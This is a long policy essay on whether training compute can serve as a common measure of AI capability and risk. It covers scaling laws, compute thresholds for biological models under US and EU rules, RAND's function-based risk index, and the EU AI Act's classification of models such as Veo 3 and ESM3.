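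The estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1×10^25 FLOP, is uncertain. Epoch AI gives it as an example of a "speculative" estimate, meaning that the true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 31, or between about 7×10^23 and 6.5×10^26 FLOP. The later list of large models labels the same estimate "low-precision" and uses "speculative" for models like Veo 3, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Even so, a video generator trained with exactly 2.1×10^25 FLOP could have used several times more or less compute than GPT-4.

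When a developer publishes too little about a language model's training, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. The method was accurate within a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models whose compute it knew. But these estimates cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores, and Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude them from that kind of analysis. The guess about Veo 3 is circular in the same way. Epoch AI classed Veo 3's predecessor, Veo 2, as a very large model partly because viewers preferred its videos to Movie Gen's.

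### Scaling laws

Compute would be useful as a common unit if a given amount of it always bought a similar amount of ability. The best evidence for something like this comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, size or data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, looked for them outside language. At OpenAI, they trained transformers to predict images, videos and mathematics problems piece by piece, much as GPT-4 predicts text. They found that one formula fits every domain:

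L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

where

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece
- L∞ is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited compute because the data are partly random
- C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant fitted for each domain
- α is an exponent that determines how quickly more compute reduces the rest of the error, called the reducible loss

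The exponents differ considerably between domains. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

| Data | α | Reduction from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | 10% | 1.9 million times |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% | 140 times |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32% | 60 times |

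The language figures are not strictly comparable with the others, because Henighan and colleagues could not estimate an irreducible loss for language. The first row therefore describes the whole loss, and subtracting an irreducible part would change the exponent. Even so, the table shows that ten times more compute does not reduce the error by the same proportion in every domain.

The losses also don't show that video models learn faster than language models in any useful sense, because they measure errors in predicting different things, and no calculation can convert one kind of error into another. A language model predicts a few letters of text at a time. A model trained on the small images predicts the strength of one colour in one pixel, and each image consists of 3,072 such values. A video model predicts a code that stands for a small patch of a frame.

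A model may also reach a low loss because the task is trivial. Henighan and colleagues found that models with a billion parameters were nearly perfect at predicting images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, a size at which hardly anyone could recognise them.

Even within one domain, loss can be a poor guide to usefulness. When the researchers retrained their image models to name the objects in photographs, larger models kept doing better, although their losses at predicting images had almost stopped falling. Someone who looked only at the loss might have concluded that further scaling was pointless.

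### What compute buys in a board game

Board games have a clearer measure of ability than loss, since players can play each other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells. In Hex, two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different points in their training, had them play each other and calculated their Elo ratings relative to a program that plays perfectly on these small boards.

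The trends were as smooth as those for language models. Between random and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, regardless of board size. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago.

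The curve ends at perfect play, however. Jones's largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, and the best players they produced were on a par with the perfect program. GPT-4's estimated training compute is about 200 million times greater. Using that much compute on 9-by-9 Hex would produce a player no better than Jones's, and it would still play only Hex. Epoch AI calculates that the first transformer, which translated between two languages at the standard of 2017, took about 7×10^18 FLOP to train, or about 70 times as much compute as perfect 9-by-9 Hex.

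A scaling law therefore shows how much one kind of model improves with more compute when the task and training method stay the same. It does not provide a way to convert performance on one task into performance on another. If a weather model and a language model were both trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, we could not conclude that they were equally broad or equally dangerous, or even that both developers had used the compute well.

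### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler give the most careful defence of compute as a regulatory measure, but they do not claim that it is a common unit of capability. Their argument concerns general-purpose models, which are mostly language models. They argue that among these models, more training compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. None of these links is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

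Supporters of training compute as a proxy for capability defend it mainly on practical grounds. Developers can calculate compute before a training run, and they have to when the run is large because it is expensive. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. A company that rents out computers can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

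Compute is also relatively hard to fake. A developer can make a model do badly on a test without reducing its abilities, but training it with less compute, using the same method and data, will normally make it worse. Heim and Koessler rate compute above capability tests for ease of measurement, outside verification and resistance to evasion, but rate its correlation with risk only "medium", below that of the tests. They therefore want to use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

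They add that a compute threshold makes sense for specialised models only where scaling laws hold. They are unsure whether those laws hold for biological models, for which research on scaling is scarce and data quality may matter more. By the same standard, a regulator would need evidence about scaling in weather forecasting before using compute to rank GraphCast against other weather models. That evidence would still not allow the regulator to rank GraphCast against GPT-4.

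### Hooker's critique

Hooker, a computer scientist, thinks compute thresholds are likely to fail even for language models, mainly because the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing. Better data, training methods and designs can make up for less compute. She found that the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters improved from an average score of 38.59% to 77.15% on a public leaderboard in about two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

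These examples are weaker evidence against compute as a measure than they look, because they compare numbers of parameters. A small model can take more compute than a large one if it trains on more data. The Commission's annex includes a 600-million-parameter language model that took 1.3×10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as the 3.8-billion-parameter model described earlier, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens rather than 3.3 trillion. Part of what Hooker describes is a shift from larger models to longer training, which a FLOP count would capture.

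Her other arguments are harder to answer. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but regulators want to know when a particular dangerous ability will appear, and such predictions have a poor record. Many published scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models. A compute cutoff also treats two models with the same training compute as equally risky, even if only one had safety training.

Hooker also raises the problem of comparing different types of systems, using Epoch AI's data for 2010 to 2024 to show that notable models for vision, biology and image generation typically took far less compute than the largest language models. Even among language models, one that covers many languages usually needs extra compute for each, so a single limit may catch it for the number of languages it covers rather than for any dangerous ability. She considers separate limits for each type of model but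 warns that governments would then have to set and update all of them correctly.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker identifies real challenges but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and how existing rules use them. A crude filter can be acceptable if it leads to closer examination and not a ban. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, makes a similar point. It concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but notes that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute.

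Much of the disagreement is about how good a first filter has to be. Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. For the most advanced language models of 2024, Heim and Koessler seem to have the stronger case, because the filter picked out roughly the right companies. Hooker's objection is stronger for specialist models, because a filter set at GPT-4's training compute would miss almost every biological and game-playing model, regardless of its capabilities.

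### Getting more from the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. As it improves, the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls, and a fixed compute threshold corresponds to increasingly capable models.

There is no agreed yearly rate for this improvement. Heim and Koessler note that only a few papers have measured it, and that researchers disagree on which test of performance to use and whether to test before or after fine-tuning. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 halves every year, it falls from 2.1×10^25 FLOP to about 2.6×10^24 in three years. But if it drops by 90% every year, it falls to 2.1×10^22 in the same period, which is within reach of many more developers.

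Estimates of training compute can also miss efficiency gains. The start-up Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model took 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4×10^24 FLOP, less than the 10^25 that Inflection had reported for its previous model. But the new model scored better, so Epoch AI assumed that it had taken at least as much compute as the previous one and recorded 10^25. That may be correct, since the estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain, but Inflection may instead have become more efficient.

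Progress in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. A better way to train protein models increases what 10^23 FLOP can achieve in biology but has no effect on chess. Even if the same amount of compute had once indicated comparable capability across domains, it would soon have stopped doing so.

Reinforcement learning has made training compute harder to count for language models too. A model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, as AlphaZero does when it wins a game. Developers now train reasoning models this way. Generating the attempts takes compute, and most of them may fail. If a regulator counts only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024, two models with the same base get the same total even if one had much more reinforcement learning.

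The Commission's broader count would include most of this practice but not the training of auxiliary models, such as a separate network that grades the attempts. This distinction is fairly clear for a chatbot, because the grader is not part of the finished product. AlphaZero has no separate grader to exclude, because a single network both judges positions and proposes moves, and it needs both functions to play.

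### Compute at run time

A trained model also uses compute every time it runs, for instance in AlphaZero's search or the written steps of a reasoning model. Using more compute when the model runs can improve the result but doesn't add to its training compute.

Jones measured how far search during play can replace training compute. On the 9-by-9 Hex board, a player trained with a tenth as much compute as another could match it by searching about 15 times as much at every move. This works only up to a point, because each network's performance levels off as its search grows. Within that range, a developer could stay below a limit on training compute and recover the lost strength through more search during play.

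*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models. If users can make a model more capable by running it with more compute, a model below a training threshold may become as powerful as one above it. A regulator could count run-time compute too, but then the same model might be below the limit when it drafts an email and above it when it works on a hard problem for a week. The paper adds that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute would probably waste most of it, because using that much well takes substantial research.

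According to research cited by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler, improvements made after pre-training, including better use of run-time compute, give the same gain as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Heim and Koessler expected such gains to stay too limited for a small model to overtake one with vastly more pre-training. Reasoning models released soon afterwards make this less certain. Epoch AI can't estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores, because these models use so much extra compute at run time that the usual relationship between scores and training compute may no longer hold.

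Run-time compute is not a common unit either. Jones found that a Hex-playing system trained with 10 times as much compute needs only about one-fifteenth of the run-time compute to play equally well, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio for systems that prove theorems or design proteins.

### Effective compute

Some researchers adjust training compute for efficiency. A model's effective compute is the amount its developers would have needed to reach the same performance with an older, fixed method. If a model took 10^24 FLOP to train but performs as well as the older method would have with 4×10^24, its effective compute is 4×10^24 FLOP. Effective compute tracks what the model can do more closely than the raw count does.

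The calculation always starts from a measure of performance. Suppose that the measure is the reducible loss R, and that the old method follows a scaling law of the kind that Henighan and colleagues found. Solving the law for compute gives

effective compute = C₀ × R^(−1/α)

where C₀ and α describe the old method in that domain. Now suppose that a new training method cuts the loss by 10% without using more compute. With the language exponent of 0.048, effective compute rises about ninefold. With the video exponent of 0.14, the same improvement counts as little more than a doubling. In Hex, where performance is an Elo rating, a gain of 250 points would count as a factor of about three. The results all come in FLOP, but each is a statement about progress along a different curve.

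Comparing a model's effective compute with GPT-4's requires a task that both models can perform. A developer can say that a new language model has four times GPT-4's effective compute, as measured by loss on some body of text. AlphaFold assigns no probabilities to sentences, so it has no such loss, and its effective compute relative to GPT-4 is undefined. It could have an effective compute relative to an earlier protein model if both were tested on predicting the same structures.

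Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. It is known only after training, and outsiders may need confidential information to check it. If it is measured with a benchmark, a developer can also lower it by making the model underperform. They suggest that a standard basket of benchmarks might one day make effective compute something like GDP per capita for AI. GDP adds up different goods by their market prices. A chess win, a protein structure and a bar exam pass have no market prices, so whoever assembled the basket would have to choose the weights.

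## Biological models and the attempt at a separate compute threshold

A regulator can set a separate cutoff for each field instead of choosing how to weight chess, proteins and bar exams against one another. The United States tried this for biology in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 set a much lower compute threshold for biological models than for AI models in general.

### Two thresholds, a factor of 1,000 apart

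The order required companies to report certain models to the federal government. The interim definition of these models, quoted in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with more than 10^23 operations on "primarily biological sequence data". A biological sequence is a string of letters that represents the building blocks of a protein, DNA or RNA. The definition counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not have avoided it by training with whole numbers, the loophole that Hooker pointed out.

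Companies above either threshold had to describe their development plans, their protection of the model against theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. The order did not ban any models. It used compute as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommend, and left it to the Secretary of Commerce to write a lasting definition.

The general threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, and the biological one was about one two-hundredth of it. In effect, one operation used to train on biological sequences counted as much as 1,000 operations used for anything else. No scaling law gives such a conversion rate. The factor makes more sense as a judgement that a biological model might be dangerous at a size where a chatbot would be harmless.

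In January 2025 the new administration revoked the order, ending the biological threshold after about 15 months. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that this also ended the duty to report.

### Models near the lower threshold

For its 2024 survey, Epoch AI collected nearly a hundred biological sequence models and singled out one, xTrimoPGLM-100B, for exceeding the threshold of 10^23 operations. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained this protein model with about 6×10^23 operations, six times the threshold. The order would probably not have applied to it, because its developers are Chinese and trained it in the first half of 2023, before the order existed.

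More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Leading models such as Meta's ESM2-15B, which works on proteins, and the Nucleotide Transformer, which works on DNA, took at least 10^22 operations to train. Even xTrimoPGLM-100B took only about as much compute to train as GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released three years earlier.

Epoch AI also estimated that the compute used for biological models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year for six years. At that rate, the successors of all these models would have crossed the threshold within little more than a year. But in Epoch AI's 2025 update, which covered more than 360 models, Villalobos and Atanasov found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a relative slowdown afterwards. The two findings are compatible because the earlier estimate fitted a single growth rate to the whole period, which would have averaged out a recent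 slowdown. Some developers kept scaling up, and Pannu and colleagues note that genomic models, which learn from DNA, have passed 10^23 since the order came out.

### What "primarily biological sequence data" leaves out

Epoch AI noted that the word "primarily" could exclude models trained on large amounts of biological data from the lower threshold. Galactica-120B, a language model for scientific text, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its training data included large protein and gene databases. The lower threshold probably did not apply to it, however, because most of the data was ordinary text.

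A larger language model could train on far more biological data without its developer having to report it. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences averaging 200 amino acids, or 1.4 trillion tokens at one token per amino acid. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses about 10 trillion tokens, so every known protein sequence would make up only 14% of its data. The biological threshold would therefore not apply, and the model's training compute would be a tenth of the general threshold. Yet the model might match or exceed the abilities of a smaller, purely biological model whose developer did have to report.

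Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, including Hooker, add in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that developers can easily manipulate the share of biological data. Suppose a developer uses 2×10^23 operations to train a model on protein sequences alone, which puts it above the biological threshold. If the developer adds slightly more text than there is protein data and keeps the number of parameters the same, training takes just over 4×10^23 operations, and less than half of the data is biological. If "primarily" means more than half, the general threshold now applies, and the model is about 250 times below it even though training took about twice as much compute.

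The share also depends on how the developer divides the data into tokens. If each token stood for three amino acids instead of one, all known protein sequences would come to less than 0.5 trillion tokens, although the model would learn from the same proteins.

The term "sequence data" also creates doubt about which models the lower threshold covers, because much biological data does not consist of strings of letters. AlphaFold learned partly from measured three-dimensional structures. The most widely used dataset in Epoch AI's 2026 database of biological models is the Protein Data Bank, a collection of such structures. Models that design small molecules, such as most conventional drugs, often learn from a chemical database called ChEMBL. The drug-design model mentioned in FLI's FAQ, which generated biochemical weapons, presumably belongs to this group. If so, the lower threshold would not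 have covered it however much compute its developers had used.

Some newer products combine biology with language. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. A plug-in for OpenAI's coding product connects the model to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. A rule based on a model's training data would miss the abilities that such a system gets from its tools. European law also raises the question of whether protein sequences themselves count as language.

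### Does risk rise with compute in biology?

Heim and Koessler propose two tests for a compute threshold in a particular domain. First, training compute must be strongly related to risk in that domain. Second, the threshold must not cover so many developers that nobody can enforce it.

The first test is hard to apply to biology because research on scaling is scarce. Heim and Koessler are most doubtful about tools such as AlphaFold, which do one specialised task. They think a threshold could make sense for models such as ESM3, which have many uses and learn from large numbers of sequences, much as a language model learns from text. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from GovAI, the research centre where both worked, also calls it an open question how far compute predicts what biological tools can do.

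In 2024, there was some evidence that scaling improved biological models. Epoch AI judged that protein language models had benefited greatly from more parameters and compute, and noted that xTrimoPGLM-100B beat the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks.

The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. NTI reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve as a base for many uses, on specific tasks. Foundation models also still struggle with cases unlike their training data. In a comparison published in November 2025, general-purpose DNA models did worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity and finding the mutations that change it, though further training might close the gap.

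This comparison is between general and specialised models, not between large and small models of the same design, so it does not show that scaling has stopped working. But it does suggest that a regulator who ranked biological models by size could easily put a less capable model first. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, claims more broadly that larger models do not consistently beat smaller ones across several classes of biological model, and that the effects of scale seem "modest or inconsistent". This source is a forum post rather than a study, and it lists the causes of better performance among the questions that still need research.

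Epoch AI emphasizes training compute much less in its 2026 database than in its work on language models. It judges that data availability and quality limit progress in biology more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities most relevant to misuse.

Data for biological models is scarce even though 7 billion protein sequences are known, nearly ten times as many as the largest training runs had used by 2024. Most of these sequences come without detailed information about what the protein does. Researchers can read DNA quickly and work out protein sequences from it, but finding a protein's structure or function usually takes laboratory work. The Protein Data Bank, which collects protein structures, grew by only 6.5% between 2022 and 2023. Pannu and colleagues also identify data on function as a barrier to better models. A developer with a good private collection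 of such data could therefore make more progress than a competitor with ten times the compute. NTI cites Isomorphic Labs as a possible example, a drug-discovery company that attributes large gains in its latest system to proprietary data and methods.

The case for a compute threshold is weak for specialised tools and still unsettled for large sequence models. A threshold for large sequence models would need evidence linking compute to dangerous abilities as well as to benchmark scores.

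### How many developers would a threshold catch?

The second test is whether a threshold would be practical. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need only about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover these tools would also cover many developers. Peppin and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds are impractical for biological tools because the tools use so little compute.

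At the prices that Heim and Koessler used for large training runs, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000. Real runs can cost far more. Training xTrimoPGLM-100B took 768 Nvidia A100 chips more than five months, or about 3 million chip-hours. Epoch AI puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations in the high millions of dollars, so a run of 10^23 would still cost less than $1 million. A well-funded university laboratory could afford that, but only a few companies can pay for a run of 10^26.

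Epoch AI's 2026 database gives an idea of how many models there are to regulate. It contains 1,196, nearly all released since September 2024. Epoch AI found about 34,000 papers through searches, then used language models to pick out the relevant ones and extract the details. Researchers checked the full entries of only 72 notable models by hand, so the totals are more reliable than any single entry. Universities built most of the models, and about half are for designing or analysing proteins or small molecules.

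Only a small part of the database has estimates of training compute, which range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. A single A100 running at half its peak speed would do 10^17 operations in about eleven minutes. A threshold of 10^23 would leave out nearly all of this range, but lowering it to 10^20 or 10^21 would mean dealing with hundreds of academic groups, many of which have never published a compute figure. Their designs vary so much that outsiders would find it hard to estimate the compute used.

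The reuse of existing models also complicates a compute threshold. About one in five models in the database (253 of 1,196) was made by further training an existing model, and 58 build on Meta's ESM-2 family. If a regulator counts the base model's compute, as the European Commission does, every model derived from one above the threshold is also above it, even if the extra training took an afternoon and only taught it to recognise one kind of enzyme. If the regulator counts only the extra training, almost all of these derived models fall below the threshold.

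The database does show why a government might want reports from these developers. Only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards, such as screening out dangerous requests or leaving hazardous sequences out of the training data. The database includes the leading general-purpose language models, 95% of which have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest. Only 2.5% of all models have a documented risk assessment.

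These figures do not measure how many of the models are dangerous. Almost all biological research poses little risk to society, as Pannu and colleagues observe, and many of the models may not need safeguards. Epoch AI also did not assess whether the safeguards work, which is uncertain for models that anyone can download because users can alter them through further training.

### Scoring tools by what they do

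A regulator could judge a model by what it helps people do instead of by how much compute it took. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe biological tools as "narrow but highly capable". A cutoff based on function would suit such tools much better than one based on breadth. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to focus on capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, and to test for them before a model's release. They prefer this to lists of known pathogens, because a list can miss new threats and give a false sense of security.

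The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools is the most systematic attempt at an assessment by function. It comes from RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how it works. The researchers began with eight categories:

- design of viral vectors, which carry genetic material into cells
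- protein engineering
- design of small biological molecules
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of a pathogen's properties
- modelling of the immune system and vaccine design
- prediction of how pathogens and their hosts interact
- design, simulation and automation of experiments

They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries by searching the literature and asking experts for suggestions. They shortlisted 367 that might have state-of-the-art capabilities, then chose 57 that covered a good mix of tasks, designs and potential for misuse. They examined which of the steps leading to harm each tool could contribute to. Each tool's final score combines its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability.

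RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the top two groups, and the third follows by subtraction:

| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The researchers chose these 57 tools partly for their advanced capabilities, so the 23% rated Red is not an estimate of the share of all biological tools that are dangerous. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of all 1,131 tools, but the researchers scored only the 57. At least eight of the Red tools (more than 60%) are open source.

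The index does not score compute, so a small tool can be rated Red and a large one can need no action. This is an advantage in a field where, as Zakaria notes, developers can build many tools with modest computing resources. The index is also closer than a compute threshold to what most people mean by "more consequential", since it covers both what a tool can do and who can get it. Two copies of the same model could receive different scores if one were free to download and the other available only to approved laboratories.

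The index has weaknesses as a legal cutoff. Experts can score a tool's maturity and availability only once it exists. That may be too late for open-source tools, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders also cannot check the ratings, since the index does not name the tools it assessed. There is a good reason for this secrecy, as a public list of the most worrying tools could help people who want to misuse them. But a company would struggle to contest a rating that it could not compare with others.

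A more basic dispute is how much any biological tool adds to the danger. Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk from current tools, which were often unreliable. Turning a design into something harmful also still required scarce skills, materials and laboratory work. They want researchers to study the whole chain of steps instead of judging a model's abilities in isolation. The index considers the chain, but a high score is an expert judgement about possible misuse, not a measurement of harm.

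Zakaria reports that researchers have since used generative models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. This weakens the argument that such tools are too unreliable to matter, but it is less informative about how much they would help someone without the researchers' training and equipment.

RAND is now building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will track new tools continuously and use a language model to screen them before experts review them. It will also offer a calculator that estimates a model's risk after developers enter its characteristics and their release plans. That could allow some assessment before release, though RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. A government would still have to decide which scores warrant action. Experts interviewed by NTI complained that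 their field has produced many evaluations without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

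## Which non-language systems existing laws cover

The laws discussed here start from training compute, and some add a condition about generality, unlike RAND's index, which scores models by function. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, and its official guidelines directly address chess programs and weather models.

### The European test

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different products. The legislators did not say how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, decided in its guidelines of July 2025 that it was not feasible to list them. It offered an "indicative criterion" instead, with two conditions:

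- the model's training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP
- the model can generate language (as text or audio), or turn text into images or video

Code counts as text, and speech counts as audio. The compute figure is the amount developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), models of that size count as general if they learned by self-supervision. Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word.

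Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission's draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the developers the Act is meant for.

Compute alone cannot distinguish a large weather model from a chatbot, so the condition on outputs is the main way to tell different kinds of systems apart. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and judged that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, sound or video.

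The Commission conceded that image and video generators usually have a narrower range than language models. It included them because they can produce almost any picture from a written prompt, which makes their output useful for many tasks. In Wiedemer and colleagues' experiments, Veo 3 could do visual tasks that nobody had trained it to do, which is another reason to include video generators.

Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model as free and open-source software are exempt from most of the documentation.

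### Exceptions in both directions

The criterion is only indicative. "Exceptionally", a model that meets it is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality, and a model that does not meet it is general-purpose if it has that generality. The Commission illustrated this with models trained on 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. All of those in the table fall outside the definition, provided they can competently do only a narrow set of tasks.

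| What the model does | Meets the criterion? | What puts it outside |
|---|---|---|
| Plays chess or video games | no | wrong kind of output, and narrow |
| Models weather or physical systems | no | wrong kind of output, and narrow |
| Transcribes speech | yes | narrow |
| Reads text aloud | yes | narrow |
| Increases the resolution of images | yes | narrow |
| Fills in missing parts of images | yes | narrow |
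| Sets lyrics to music | yes | narrow |
| Makes sound effects | yes | narrow |

The Commission counted the model that sharpens images as meeting the criterion because that model generates images, although the criterion mentions only text-to-image models.

Every exception in these examples excludes a model from the definition. The Commission gave no example of a model that fails the criterion but still counts as general-purpose, so developers have little guidance on what such a model would look like.

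The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who disagrees with them would have to be ready to defend its own interpretation.

### The systemic-risk tier

Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must also test the models for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These extra duties don't apply to other kinds of model, however dangerous they may be.

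A general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk under the EU AI Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the compute before a large training run begins.

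The Act compares models with the most advanced ones of the day, whereas the 2023 pause letter compared them with a fixed product, GPT-4. The Commission says explicitly that it has no fixed level of capability in mind. GPT-4's estimated training compute is above the threshold, so the law would presume that a model just like it has high-impact capabilities. But anyone who released such a model today could show that newer models are far ahead of it.

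The Act lets a developer argue that its model does not belong in the tier by submitting evidence with its notification, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It generally does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage.

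The European Commission can also place a general-purpose model in the tier by designation, even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the data, compute, benchmark results and the types of input and output. According to a Commission FAQ, a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. A developer must wait at least six months after designation to ask for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

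### Which advanced models?

Veo 3 turns text into video, so it meets the output condition, and Epoch AI believes its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, the law presumes Veo 3 has high-impact capabilities unless Google shows otherwise. Google could try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that the most advanced models write software and pass professional exams, which Veo 3 cannot do.

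Whether that argument would succeed depends on which models Veo 3 is compared with. Recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, refers to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", which suggests a single group led by language models. But Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". Under that approach, Google would have to compare Veo 3 with other video generators, which would make its argument much weaker.

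The annex governs designation, not the presumption based on compute, so it does not settle the question. I expect the Commission to compare a video model with other video models, because the reference to each modality would otherwise have little purpose.

### Attempts to measure generality

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, has commissioned outside experts to look for better measures than compute. The European Commission (2025) announced six of their reports, on subjects including compute thresholds, generality, capabilities and how many people a model reaches.

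Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, tackle generality. The abstract of *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, which presents the framework, divides cognition into four domains:

- attention and scanning
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

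The proposal is to measure a model's ability in each of the four areas with the demand scales that Zhou and colleagues developed, and combine the results into a single measure of generality. Those scales so far cover only text, so AlphaFold and ESM3 would have no results to combine.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) deals with the higher tier. According to its abstract in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the proposed method combines scores on several benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to the exam given to GPT-4) and HumanEval (a programming test). It weights the scores using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. The authority would then choose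 a reference model and use its score as the cutoff.

That would revive the idea behind "more powerful than GPT-4", this time with a stated test and a reference model that the authority could update. It would work for chatbots but not for video generators such as Veo 3, which a programming test cannot measure.

Neither proposal is law. The JRC's reports do not necessarily represent the Commission's position, and the Commission has said only that it may take benchmarks into account in the future.

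### Does ESM3 escape?

The protein model ESM3 has become the main test case for the output condition. It works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. A user supplies some of this information, such as part of the sequence and keywords for the function, and the model fills in the rest.

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the guidelines leave such models unregulated. The largest version of ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model, but it appears to fail the criterion because it generates proteins instead of human language. If so, the Commission cannot designate it as a systemic risk either.

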